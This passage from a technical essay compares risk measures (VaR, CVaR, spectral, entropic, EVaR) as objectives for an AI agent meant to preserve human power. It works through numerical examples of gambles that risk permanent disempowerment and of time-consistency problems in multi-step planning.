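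Positive homogeneity means that multiplying the bits in every outcome by some factor multiplies the measure by the same factor. An agent that declines the gamble must also decline a gamble on 24 bits or 0 when keeping gives 20. This property is the hardest to justify for human power, because a designer might well want more caution when the stakes are higher. The entropic measure, which values the gamble at only 6.6 bits when ρ = 1, lacks this property and so is not coherent.

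Superadditivity requires two projects together to be worth at least as much as the sum of their separate values. This suits human power because bits add up across independent parts of life, but VaR violates it. Suppose one project gives a person 6 bits at work with a 96% chance and 0 bits otherwise, and an independent project does the same at home. Each has a VaR of 6 bits at α = 5%, because its 4% chance of failure is below the tail level. The chance that at least one project fails is 7.84%, so the VaR of the two together is also only 6 bits, half the sum. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* makes the same point with two bonds, of which at most one can default.

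This defect could lead an agent to make people more vulnerable. Suppose the agent can make both parts of the person's life depend on one system, so that they fail together 4% of the time. The VaR is then 12 bits, twice the figure for independent projects, so the agent prefers the single system even though it raises the person's chance of losing everything from 0.16% to 4%. CVaR at 5% favors the independent projects, at 5.8 bits against 2.4 for the single system.

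CVaR satisfies all four axioms. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) reports a stronger result, restated here for gains instead of losses: CVaR is the least cautious coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes and never exceeds VaR. A designer who wants to fix VaR while adding as little caution as possible would therefore choose CVaR.

Some financial researchers treat the axioms as part of the definition of "risk measure". *Expected Shortfall* compares incoherent measures of risk to incoherent measures of temperature and declines to call them risk measures. This definition is too strict for human power, where the case for positive homogeneity is doubtful.

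### Inflating the probability of disaster

Artzner and colleagues also show that every coherent measure of gains is the lowest expected value over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as probable as in the original. At α = 5%, the limit is 20 times, so the lowest expected value for the gamble comes from raising the chance of disempowerment from 1% to 20%. This leaves 80% for the prize and gives 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 bits. At α = 10%, the chance can rise only to 10%, which gives 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 bits.

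In the choice between keeping and gambling, an agent that maximizes CVaR therefore acts like an expected-value maximizer that multiplies its model's probability of disempowerment by 1/α. At α = 5%, it gambles only if that probability is below one in 120, compared with one in six for an agent that maximizes expected value using the model's original probability.

Cohen and Hutter's agent also judges policies by an unfavorable distribution, but it takes that distribution from a set of plausible models, whereas CVaR reweights the probabilities of a single model. If that model's probability of disaster is a hundredth of the true value, multiplying it by 20 still leaves it too low.

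### Judging by the worst case alone

As α falls toward zero, the limit on stretching disappears and only the worst possible outcome counts. Mortensen and Talebi describe this as arguably the most risk-averse measure. Under this measure, the gamble is worth 0 bits, so the agent declines it no matter how large the prize or how small the chance of disempowerment.

That works in the example because keeping is perfectly safe. In practice, inaction also carries some risk. If keeping has even a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent disempowerment, its worst case is also 0 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer it to a gamble with a 50% chance of the same outcome.

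An agent cannot reliably learn worst-case values from experience either. Mortensen and Talebi prove this with two environments, one where an action always leads to a permanently good state and another where the same action has a tiny chance of leading to a permanently bad one. The worst-case values are far apart however small that chance is, but a long run of good results is almost equally probable in both environments. If the chance is one in a million, their bound implies that a method with an error rate of at most 5% in each environment needs more than about 2.3 million trials. This number grows without limit as the chance shrinks.

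CVaR requires only a finite number of trials, but when the agent applies the measure at every step, that number grows in proportion to 1/α², where α is the tail level. Lowering α from 5% to 1% would therefore require about 25 times as many trials.

### Weighting the whole distribution

CVaR depends only on the tail. If two actions have the same worst 5% of outcomes, an agent with this objective is indifferent between them, even if one gives people 12 bits in all other cases and the other gives them 20.

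Spectral risk measures avoid this by giving weight to the whole distribution:

M(X) = ∫ φ(q) VaR_q(X) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

The weights φ(q) are never negative, average to 1 and never give a better outcome more weight than a worse one. Equal weights give the expected value. Setting the weight to 1/α for q up to α and to zero above α gives CVaR. VaR does not meet these conditions because it puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on the worse outcomes below it.

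One simple spectral measure is a blend of expected value and CVaR. An equal blend at α = 5% values the gamble at 10.74 bits, so the agent takes it. The agent keeps only if CVaR makes up more than about 82% of the blend. Another spectral measure is the expected lowest value among k independent draws from the distribution. It values the gamble at 12 × 0.99^k bits, because a single disaster among the draws brings the lowest value to zero. The agent keeps only if k is 19 or more. Both measures give weight to every outcome, but they lead to the cautious choice only when they weight the worst cases heavily.

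*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that spectral measures reward spreading risk across separate projects, but not across projects that always succeed or fail together. In the example of work and home, each project alone has a CVaR of 1.2 bits, and when both depend on one system, their combined CVaR is exactly 2.4 bits.

Decision theorists have developed a similar idea as an account of preferences. The economist John Quiggin proposed rank-dependent utility in the 1980s, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a version of it as a standard of rational choice. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and r reflects the person's attitude to risk. If utility equals bits, the gamble is worth r(0.99) × 12. A moderately cautious function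 such as r(p) = p² gives 11.76 bits, so the agent gambles. It would choose to keep only if r(0.99) were below 0.83.

Unlike expected utility, this theory can explain the usual choices in Allais's problem. Suppose r(p) = p², $1 million has a utility of 1, and $5 million has a utility of 2. The certain million is worth 1 and the alternative bet about 0.99, so the person takes the million. In the other pair, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million about 0.012, so the person takes the chance at the larger prize.

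Theories of this kind give up independence, so an outcome shared by two options can affect the choice between them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some unrelated event will give people 20 bits whatever the agent does, and the choice between keeping and gambling matters only if the event does not happen. At α = 5%, keeping then has a CVaR of 10 bits and gambling has one of 11.52, so the agent plans to gamble. If it later learns that the event has not happened, it faces the original choice and keeps. Such reversals make CVaR hard to use for decisions made over several steps.

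A defender of CVaR could reply that the overall chance of disaster is lower in the combined case, at 0.2% instead of 1%, so the agent can accept more risk. Heitzig and Potham instead include independence among their axioms for uncertainty, which rules out both VaR and CVaR.

### Mean minus variance

An older approach, which goes back to Harry Markowitz's work on investment portfolios in 1952, subtracts a penalty for spread from the expected value:

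E[X] − λ × Var(X).

The variance, Var(X), is the average squared distance from the mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The gamble has a mean of 11.88 bits and a variance of about 1.43. With λ = 1/2, the gamble is worth about 11.2 bits, so the agent takes it. The agent declines the gamble only if λ is above about 1.32.

Variance also penalizes good surprises. Suppose an action leaves people with their 10 bits in 90% of cases and raises them to 20 in the other 10%. The action can't leave anyone worse off, but its mean is 11 and its variance is 9, so with λ = 1/2 it is worth only 6.5 bits and the agent rejects it, which violates monotonicity.

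The function u that Mortensen and Talebi use for mean–variance levels off for large surpluses, which removes this problem. The free chance is then worth about 10.06 bits, just enough for the agent to take it. The original gamble is still worth 11.2 bits, so an agent using the repaired measure also accepts the 1% chance of permanent disempowerment.

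## Entropic risk: exponential weight on bad outcomes

Mean minus variance rejects a free chance at 20 bits, and the version that repairs this fault accepts a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment. The entropic risk measure takes the free chance and declines the gamble. It values an action at

−(1/ρ) log2 E[2^(−ρX)],

where X is human power in bits and ρ (rho), the uncertainty aversion, is a positive number that the designer chooses. The agent gives each possible outcome a penalty of 2^(−ρX), averages the penalties according to their probabilities, and converts the average back into bits. With ρ = 1, the penalty is 1 for 0 bits, 1/2 for 1 bit and 1/1,024 for 10 bits. The step from 0 bits to 1 therefore lowers the penalty 2,048 times as much as the step from 11 to 12.

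The gamble's average penalty is 0.99 × 1/4,096 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0102. This converts to 6.61 bits, well below the 10 bits from keeping. The free chance is worth 10.15 bits.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) explains that the formula is the certainty equivalent of an agent with exponential utility. For positive ρ, it never exceeds the expected value. It approaches the expected value as ρ falls toward zero and the worst case as ρ grows. Economists use the same mathematics for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over money.

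| Uncertainty aversion ρ | Value of the gamble | Most it could be worth with any prize | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.81 bits | 66.4 bits | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 10.59 bits | 13.3 bits | Gamble |
| 0.58 | 10.00 bits | 11.5 bits | Either |
| 1 | 6.61 bits | 6.64 bits | Keep |
| 2 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | Keep |

For small risks, the entropic measure is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Bäuerle and Rieder (2017), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time*, give this approximation, which in bits is about E[X] − 0.35ρ × Var(X) and is exact for a normal distribution. It is very inaccurate for the gamble, where it gives 11.39 bits with ρ = 1, because a rare, very large loss adds little to the variance but dominates the average penalty.

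### An average of options

When ρ = 1, entropic risk amounts to taking the harmonic mean of the number of options. An outcome of X bits is equivalent to N = 2^X sure options, so its penalty is 1/N, and inverting the average penalty gives the harmonic mean. A car's average speed over stretches of road of equal length is also a harmonic mean, and one very slow stretch can greatly lower it. The gamble's harmonic mean is about 98 options, compared with 1,024 for keeping.

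Other values of ρ give other averages. As ρ approaches zero, the measure becomes the geometric mean, which for the gamble is 3,769 options, equivalent to 11.88 expected bits. With ρ = −1, it is the ordinary average, 4,055 options. This is an example of the risk-favoring formula that Heitzig and Potham decided against.

An agent that maximizes softly may still choose the gamble despite its low score. With ρ = 1, the odds of choosing one action over another under Heitzig and Potham's policy are the ratio of their harmonic means, raised to a power that sets how strongly the agent maximizes. The score for keeping is 10.5 times the score for gambling, so the agent gambles about 9% of the time if the power is 1 and about once in 127,000 choices if it is 5.

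### Why only linear and exponential forms remain

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula in their Proposition 6 from axioms about how to combine possible futures. The axioms require an action's value to depend only on the probability distribution of human power and to rise continuously as that distribution improves. They also include independence, which CVaR violates. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result behind expected utility, then implies that the agent must rank actions by the expected value of f(X) for some increasing function f.

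The next axiom, which determines the shape of f, is that delaying all goals equally must not change the ranking. If γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, one extra step of waiting for every goal reduces a person's power by 0.029 bits, so about 34 extra steps reduce it by 1 bit. An agent that declines the gamble must also decline it if people will have to wait those 34 steps whatever it does. Otherwise the agent could become less cautious about the same relative loss simply because the consequences were further away.

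The axiom thus requires rankings to survive a common shift in bits. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, give a short proof of what this implies. In terms of gains, it runs as follows:

1. If f(X) and f(X + m) rank all gambles alike, each must be a rescaled copy of the other. Hence f(x + m) = a(m) f(x) + b(m), with a(m) positive.
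2. Shifting by m and then by n is the same as shifting by m + n, so a(m + n) = a(m) × a(n). The continuous solutions are a(m) = 1 for every m, and a(m) = 2^(−ρm) for some ρ other than zero.
3. If a(m) = 1, each extra bit raises f by the same amount. Then f is a straight line and the agent maximizes expected power.
4. If a(m) = 2^(−ρm), then f is an exponential, up to a constant and a change of scale. It is −2^(−ρx) when ρ is positive, which penalizes risk, and 2^(−ρx) when ρ is negative, which favors risk.

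As with I and P, the logarithm is taken outside the average so that the measure adds across independent parts of a person's life. The average penalty for two independent parts is the product of their separate averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Heitzig and Potham leave out the factor 1/ρ, so their figure is ρ times the certainty equivalent. This does not change how actions rank.

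Additivity alone would allow measures that independence excludes. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), a measure that adds up across independent gambles and never falls when the outcomes improve is a weighted average of entropic certainty equivalents, possibly with different values of ρ. One excluded measure is an equal blend of expected value and the entropic measure with ρ = 1. It values the gamble at 9.24 bits, so the agent keeps, but a prize above about 13.5 bits would change its choice.

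Independence also prevents the reversal in which an agent using CVaR planned to gamble but later chose to keep. In the same example, an unrelated event has an 80% chance of giving people 20 bits. Under the entropic measure with ρ = 1, the plan to keep is worth 12.3 bits and the plan to gamble is worth 8.9, so the agent plans to keep and does so.

Because of the shift axiom, the agent also does not need to track a running total of its rewards, whereas under CVaR it must. Past gains add the same amount to every option, so they cancel out when the agent compares options. For example, Bäuerle and Rieder show that, with exponential utility, the decision of when to stop collecting a reward does not depend on how much has already accumulated.

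### A ceiling that no prize can raise

Suppose an action leaves people with 0 bits with probability p. The disaster alone contributes p to the average penalty, and the other outcomes can only add to it. The certainty equivalent therefore cannot exceed

(1/ρ) log2(1/p).

With p = 1% and ρ = 1, this ceiling is 6.64 bits. The 12-bit prize already brings the gamble's value to 6.61 bits, so an unlimited prize would add only 0.03 bits. Under CVaR at 5%, by contrast, any prize above 12.5 bits makes the agent gamble.

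The agent declines the gamble, however large the prize, if the ceiling is no higher than the 10 bits from keeping. This happens when the chance of disempowerment, p, is at least 2^(−10ρ). That limit is one in 32 for ρ = 0.5, one in 1,024 for ρ = 1, and about one in a million for ρ = 2. Below the limit, the agent accepts if the prize is large enough, but the prize's size has little effect on how much risk it accepts. With ρ = 1, it accepts a chance of disempowerment below one in 1,365 for the 12-bit prize, and no prize can raise that threshold above one in 1,024.

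This protection is weaker for people who have less to lose. If keeping gives people only 3 bits, the limit at ρ = 1 is one in eight. The agent would accept a 12% chance of permanently leaving them with no choice in exchange for probably giving them 12 bits. A designer might object to this, since people with eight options may value them as much as others value a thousand.

The exponential form also limits the value of harmless opportunities. At ρ = 1, a gamble with equal chances of unlimited power and 10 bits is worth only 11 bits. The agent would choose a guaranteed 11.1 bits over the gamble, even though it could not leave anyone worse off than they are now.

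Unlike the worst-case measure, the entropic measure still distinguishes between actions when none is perfectly safe. If keeping carries a one-in-a-billion chance of disempowerment, its value falls by about a millionth of a bit, and it still ranks far above an even chance of disaster. Suppose instead that every action carries a 1% chance of 0 bits. Raising the outcome in the other 99% of cases from 10 bits to 12 then adds 0.1 bits to the certainty equivalent, while halving the risk adds almost 0.9, so the agent will put most of its effort into reducing the risk.

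To use this measure well, an agent has to estimate very small probabilities. With ρ = 1, a one-in-4,096 chance of 0 bits adds as much to the average penalty as a certain 12 bits. Mortensen and Talebi prove that when an agent applies the measure at every step, the number of trials it needs can grow exponentially with the product of its uncertainty aversion and its planning horizon. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, find the same exponential growth for an agent that learns from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. An agent that must never cause permanent disempowerment faces a similar limit on experimenting.

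### An opponent who pays to change the odds

The entropic measure has an equivalent form that shows how it treats probabilities:

the minimum over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/ρ) KL(Q‖P) }.

Here P is the distribution in the agent's world model and Q is any alternative distribution. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, after which the entropic risk measure is named. It is the average of log2(Q/P) under Q and measures, in bits, how far Q departs from P. Bäuerle and Rieder interpret the formula as a game against nature, in which an opponent chooses Q to minimize the total, but each bit of divergence from P adds 1/ρ bits to that total.

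In the example with ρ = 1, the opponent's best choice is to raise the chance of disaster from 1% to 97.6%. The model puts the odds of disaster at 1 to 99, and the disaster's penalty is 4,096 times the prize's, so the new odds are 4,096 to 99, or about 41 to 1. Expected power under these odds is 0.28 bits. Departing from the model adds 6.33 bits, for a total of 6.61 bits.

When the agent evaluates small changes to the gamble, it acts as if disaster had a probability of 97.6%. Adding a thousandth of a bit to the disaster outcome is worth about as much to it as adding 41 thousandths of a bit to the prize. But the 6.33 bits also matter when it chooses between keeping and gambling. An agent that simply believed in a 97.6% chance of disaster would value the gamble at 0.28 bits.

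The ceiling follows from this form because the opponent can always make the disaster certain. That leaves 0 expected bits and a departure of log2(1/p), so the total cannot exceed (1/ρ) log2(1/p). A larger prize also makes the distortion stronger, and with a prize of 20 bits the odds of disaster become more than 10,000 to 1. CVaR at 5% never multiplies a probability by more than 20, however large the prize, so under CVaR a large enough prize can outweigh the disaster.

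### Why the scale of power matters

*Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) classifies the entropic measure as convex but not positively homogeneous. Convexity, restated for gains, means that a weighted mix of two projects is worth at least the same weighted average of their separate values, so the measure never penalizes diversification. The measure is not coherent, because coherence also requires positive homogeneity.

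Multiplying every outcome by some factor has the same effect on choices as multiplying ρ by that factor. With ρ = 0.5, the agent takes the original gamble because it is worth 10.59 bits and keeping gives 10. If every outcome doubles, the gamble offers 24 bits or 0 and keeping gives 20. The agent then declines the gamble, which is worth 13.2 bits.

A setting of ρ = 1 has no definite meaning until the designer fixes the scale of power, and other parameters in Heitzig and Potham's metric change that scale. Suppose that within each outcome, everyone has equal power, and that only one period counts. Each extra bit per person then raises aggregate power P by ξ bits, where ξ is the aversion to inequality. An agent with ρ = 1 and ξ = 2 therefore treats a shared gamble the same way as an agent that applies ρ = 2 to one person's power in bits.

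The effect is extreme for a large population. Protecting one person's last bit among 8 billion people takes a ξ of about 33. With that ξ and ρ = 1, the agent would be indifferent between everyone sharing the original gamble and everyone having 0.2 bits for sure. To restore the caution of ρ = 1 on the scale of individual power, the designer would have to lower ρ to about 0.03. The designer therefore cannot set ξ and ρ separately, even though they express different values.

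The entropic measure can also violate superadditivity when projects fail together. With ρ = 1, each of the earlier projects at work and at home is worth 4.2 bits alone. Together they are worth 8.4 bits if they are independent, but only 4.6 if both depend on one system. An agent using this measure therefore has a strong reason to avoid making people depend on a single system.

A designer cannot get independence, coherence and moderate caution together by changing the formula. Beiglböck and colleagues show that the only coherent members of the entropic family are its two extremes, expected value and the worst case.

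A designer could instead keep independence and replace the shift axiom with positive homogeneity. Bäuerle and Rieder report that f must then be a logarithm or a power function. Applied to bits, a logarithm gives 0 bits a score of minus infinity, so the agent refuses every action with any chance of disempowerment. A power function with a positive exponent is unbounded above, so a large enough potential gain always outweighs the risk. Only the exponential form puts a finite limit on the value of a risky action that depends on the probability of disempowerment.

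### Entropic value at risk

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced a coherent relative of the entropic measure in 2012, called entropic value at risk (EVaR). In the version for gains given by Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, and converted to bits, it is

EVaR_α(X) = the maximum over ρ of { −(1/ρ) log2 E[2^(−ρX)] − (1/ρ) log2(1/α) }.

The designer now chooses a tail level α, and the formula finds ρ. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives it from Chernoff's inequality, which limits the probability of a low outcome:

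P(X ≤ x) ≤ 2^(ρx) × E[2^(−ρX)].

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for x gives the expression in braces. The chance of an outcome at or below this x is at most α, so x is a lower bound on VaR. Choosing the best ρ gives the tightest bound this method allows.

For the gamble at α = 5%, the best ρ is about 0.7. The entropic certainty equivalent is then 9.0 bits, and subtracting 6.2 leaves an EVaR of 2.8 bits. VaR at the same level is 12 bits and CVaR is 9.6. Delbaen shows that EVaR never exceeds CVaR at the same tail level, and here it is 6.8 bits lower. An agent using EVaR declines the gamble at any α below about 72%, whereas one using CVaR declines it only below 6%.

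EVaR can also be written in terms of an opponent who changes the model's probabilities. The opponent faces no penalty for changing them but can move them at most log2(1/α) bits from the model, which is 4.3 bits at α = 5%. Within that limit, the opponent can raise the chance of disaster from 1% to about 77%, compared with 20% under CVaR.

Because EVaR is coherent, it removes the dependence on scale, but also the ceiling on a gamble's value. With a 1% chance of disaster and α = 5%, EVaR is about 23% of the prize, so the agent gambles for any prize above 43 bits, or nearly 9 trillion options. This is far more than CVaR requires, but an agent whose model allows for such prizes would still accept the risk. As with CVaR, the agent declines at every prize only if the probability of disaster is at least α.

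## Risk that accumulates over a long future

The calculations so far concern a single gamble, but an agent may take the same small risk repeatedly. Suppose it can operate a system that raises people's power from 10 bits to 12 but has a 0.1% chance each year of permanently reducing it to 0. VaR at 5% is unaffected by a 0.1% chance, so an agent that applies it to each year separately operates the system every year. Over 100 years, the chance of disempowerment is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

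The table values the system by people's power at the end of the period. Without the system, they have 10 bits.

| Measure | Over one year | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 11.99 bits | 10.86 bits |
| VaR at 5% | 12 bits | 0 bits |
| CVaR at 5% | 11.76 bits | 0 bits |
| Entropic, ρ = 1 | 9.65 bits | 3.39 bits |

Under VaR and CVaR, the system is worth running for one year but not for a century. VaR stays at 12 bits for periods of up to 51 years and drops to 0 at 52, when the total chance passes 5%. Under the entropic measure, the system is not worth running for either period, but only because a yearly chance of 0.1% is already too much risk for the gain. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, the system would be worth 11.5 bits over one year and 6.6 over a century. An agent that looked only one year ahead would then run the system every year, whereas one that looked a century ahead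 would not.

### Judging the future once or at every step

An agent can apply its risk measure to a long future in two ways. It can apply the measure once, to the probability distribution of outcomes over the whole future. Or it can work backward from the last step to the present, using the measure to value each state it might be in at that step and treating those values as the outcomes of the step before. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) calls the first kind of measure static and the second nested.

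Mortensen and Talebi note that whole-horizon risk is often easier to interpret but may let an agent pass through dangerous states as long as the total risk stays acceptable. Nested risk discourages the agent at every step from entering such states, which can make it too cautious.

However, nested CVaR can be less cautious than whole-horizon CVaR. In the example, it multiplies each year's chance of disaster by 20, from 0.1% to 2%. The system's value after 100 years is then 12 × 0.98^100, or 1.6 bits, whereas its whole-horizon CVaR is 0. The nested result depends on how the world model divides up time, and it would also be 0 if the designer modeled the century as one step instead of 100.

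Nested CVaR also depends on when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose the original gamble comes with a 10% chance of a warning, and disaster happens only after a warning, 10% of the time. The overall chance of disaster is still 1%, so whole-horizon CVaR at 5% is still 9.6 bits. Nested CVaR assigns 0 bits to the state after a warning, because the 10% chance of disaster is above the 5% tail level. It then assigns 0 bits to the whole gamble, because the chance of a warning is also 10%. An agent using nested CVaR would therefore prefer not to have a warning that nobody can act on.

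### A cautious plan that the agent abandons

A risk measure is time-consistent if a plan that ranks best at the start still ranks best when its later steps arrive. Whole-horizon CVaR lacks this property. In the earlier example, the agent planned to gamble but later chose to keep. An agent can also plan to keep and later choose to gamble.

Suppose there is a 4% chance that some event outside the agent's control permanently leaves people with 0 bits this year. If it doesn't happen, the agent chooses next year between keeping 10 bits and a gamble with a 99% chance of 14 bits and a 1% chance of 0. At the start, if the agent plans to keep the 10 bits, the worst 5% of cases are 4% with 0 bits and 1% with 10, so CVaR is 2 bits. If it plans to gamble, the total chance of 0 bits is 4.96%, and CVaR is 0.11 bits. The agent therefore plans to keep the 10 bits.

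If the event does not happen, the agent recalculates CVaR for its current choice. The gamble's CVaR is 0.8 × 14, or 11.2 bits, compared with 10 for keeping, so the agent gambles. At the start, the outside event took up most of the 5% tail, and almost any further risk filled the rest. Once that danger has passed, the agent assesses the gamble's risk over a whole new 5% tail.

Nested CVaR removes the reversal, but the resulting consistency is not enough to make the agent cautious. The agent values next year's choice at 11.2 bits from the beginning, so it plans to gamble and does so. It values the whole plan at (4 × 0 + 1 × 11.2)/5 = 2.24 bits, about 20 times the plan's actual average over the worst 5% of cases.

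Rojas and Lee argue that neither approach suits an agent that keeps learning indefinitely. A whole-horizon measure with a fixed end date leaves out everything after that date, and one without an end date would require unlimited memory. They object that the time consistency of nested measures prevents new observations from changing which outcomes the agent considers riskier. That objection seems too strong. A time-consistent agent can rank a gamble lower today and higher tomorrow after good news, if it already planned to respond to such news that way. The objection applies only to news that the agent's world model did not allow for.

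### Which measures allow step-by-step planning

Few measures avoid these difficulties. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) proves that the entropic measure is the only dynamic risk measure that is law invariant, relevant and time consistent, with expected value as the limiting case of no risk aversion. A measure is law invariant if the value it assigns depends only on the probability distribution of final outcomes. It is relevant if adding a possible loss to an otherwise certain outcome lowers the value, however improbable the loss.

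Nested CVaR fails law invariance, as the example with the warning shows, and whole-horizon CVaR fails time consistency. The original theorem assumes an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove that the same restriction holds with only two periods, so it applies even when there is just one intermediate decision.

Kupper and Schachermayer show that a designer who also gives up translation invariance can use the certainty equivalent of any expected-utility maximizer.

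The entropic measure works because averaging penalties in stages gives the same result as averaging them all at once. In the two-year example with ρ = 1, the plan to keep is worth 4.61 bits at the start and the plan to gamble is worth 4.33. A year later, keeping is worth 10 bits and gambling is worth 6.6. The agent prefers to keep at both times, and the nested and whole-horizon values are identical.

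Discounting breaks this agreement. Suppose the agent applies the entropic measure to a discounted sum of yearly power, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The discount multiplies an outcome 60 years away by 0.99^60, or about 0.55. Shrinking every outcome has the same effect as lowering ρ by the same factor, so an agent with ρ = 1 plans for that year as if ρ were 0.55, and would take the original gamble over one year's power. When the year arrives, the agent applies ρ = 1 to undiscounted outcomes and declines the gamble.

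Mortensen and Talebi report that the discounted whole-horizon problem has no obvious optimality equation for step-by-step planning. They use the nested version, in which the value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the entropic value of what follows. This recursion gives a Bellman equation, and the problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

### Planning for CVaR with a larger state

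A designer who prefers whole-horizon CVaR can still make the agent follow its original plan, but the agent must also remember how much reward it has accumulated. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a method for this in 2011 that uses the target formula for CVaR and includes the accumulated reward in each state of the world model.

In the two-year example, the best target is 10 bits. An agent that remembers this target next year expects no shortfall from keeping and an average shortfall of 0.1 bits from gambling. It gets no credit for the extra 4 bits, so it keeps as planned.

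*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains that researchers have considered methods that track a running total computationally inefficient, because the total can take any value in an unbounded range. Many therefore tried to track the current tail level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the two-year example, the outside event uses up 4% of the 5% tail, which leaves 1% for the 96% of cases in which the event does not happen. The agent should therefore judge next year's choice at a tail level of 1/96, or about 1.04%, instead of 5%. At that level, the gamble is worth only 0.56 bits.

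This update correctly evaluates a fixed plan. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed using it to search for the best plan, and many later algorithms built on theirs. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this search can fail to find the best plan, no matter how finely it divides the tail levels.

Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and a tail level of 50%. In one state, the agent receives 10. In the other, it can choose a certain 0 or a bet with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50. If it plans to bet, the worst half of all cases consists of the 20% with −50 and 30% with 10, which average −14. If it plans to take 0, the worst half averages 0. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the flawed method gives 4.

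The error comes from the order of moves in the game that defines CVaR. An opponent shifts probability toward bad outcomes, and the agent should commit to a plan before the opponent chooses how to shift it. The flawed method lets the agent choose its action after it knows how the opponent has divided the tail between the two states. If the opponent shifts enough probability to hurt one action, the agent switches to the other, which no actual plan can do.

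Godbout and Durand prove that the value the method assigns to a plan is never below the plan's true CVaR. Any error therefore makes the plan look safer than it is, which is dangerous for an agent that is supposed to avoid disasters. They also construct an example where no single policy that tracks the tail level is best for every starting level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each degree of caution.

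Hau and colleagues find that the mistake affects several published algorithms and an application to automated driving. A similar method for entropic value at risk gives wrong values even for a fixed plan. The method of Bäuerle and Ott remains correct. A tail-level method for VaR is also correct, because VaR does not involve an opponent of this kind. VaR, which ignores rare disasters, is therefore one of the easier measures to plan for.

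### Long-term human power

Heitzig and Potham avoid the conflict between discounting and exponential risk aversion by discounting penalties instead of bits. They first combine aggregate power P over time for one possible course of events:

T = −log2 Σ γ^k 2^(−ηP_k),

where P_k is aggregate power k steps from now. They then combine the possible courses of events into long-term power:

L = −log2 E[2^(−ρT)] = −log2 E[(Σ γ^k 2^(−ηP_k))^ρ].

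The agent's discount factor for future power is γ, which is separate from the discount factor for people's goals. The parameter η (eta) sets the agent's aversion to uneven power over time, and ρ sets its aversion to uncertainty. With η = 1 and almost no discounting, two years at 10 bits give T = 9, while one year at 12 bits and one at 8 give only T = 7.9, even though the average is the same.

The axioms for T resemble those for power across people. Years with equal power in two futures do not affect the comparison, and adding the same initial year to both does not change which ranks higher. Together, these conditions lead to a constant discount factor γ, which is below 1 because moving power to an earlier date raises T. Invariance to delay again leaves a linear form and two exponential ones, and Heitzig and Potham choose the one that penalizes unevenness. Another of their axioms already excludes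 the other two, because it requires that adding a final state in which everyone has unlimited power not change T. Such a state would add an infinite amount in the linear form and in the form that rewards unevenness.

The exponential penalty offsets much of the discounting. Suppose each step is a year, γ is 0.99, η and ρ are 1, and P is one person's power. If P stays at 10 bits forever, the penalties sum to 100/1,024, or about 0.098, and L is 3.36. If P instead fell permanently to 0 bits after 690 years, the sum would double and L would drop by one bit. If the agent discounted bits directly, the same loss would reduce its total by only 0.1%.

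With these settings, the agent rejects the system with a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, which has an L of −3.2. It would run the system only if the yearly chance were below about one in 135,000. An agent using the entropic measure with ρ = 1 on a single gamble with the same prize would accept a chance of disaster of up to one in 1,365, about 100 times as high. An agent that maximized the expected discounted sum of bits would accept a yearly chance of up to 0.2%.

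Heitzig and Potham (2025) work through a similar case, in which an agent decides whether a person may have a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person a little more choice, but at every step they might take it by mistake. For a person with 100 options and γ = 0.99, the agent provides the pill only if the chance of this mistake is below about one in a million per step.

When ρ = 1, L satisfies a Bellman equation:

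2^(−L(s)) = 2^(−ηP(s)) + γ E[2^(−L(s′))],

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. The total expected penalty is the present penalty plus the discounted expected penalty from the next state on. In a terminal state, where the model ends, the equation has no second term. The agent can compute L by working backward from the end, or learn it from samples. Heitzig and Potham expect to rely on this for world models that are too large for exact calculation.

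For any other ρ, the agent must raise the whole sum of penalties to a power, so past penalties affect how it ranks future ones. Let ρ = 2 and η = 1, and ignore discounting. Suppose people will have 0 bits for two years and then recover to 10 for one final year. The agent can leave them with 10 bits that year or take a gamble that gives them 0 bits with probability 0.05% and 12 bits otherwise. At the start, it plans to gamble. When the final year arrives, L no longer includes the two bad years, and the agent chooses to keep the 10 bits. It could avoid this reversal by tracking the penalties so far, but it would need a larger state, as with CVaR.

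### One setting for two attitudes

Setting ρ = 1 is convenient, but a designer who then wants more caution about lasting disempowerment must also accept a stronger aversion to uneven power over time. Suppose power stays constant in every possible future and only its level is uncertain. If the level is X bits, the sum of penalties is 2^(−ηX)/(1 − γ), and raising this sum to the power ρ gives 2^(−ηρX) times a constant. The agent therefore ranks these futures by the entropic measure with an uncertainty aversion of ηρ. At ρ = 1 this equals η, which also sets the aversion to uneven power over time.

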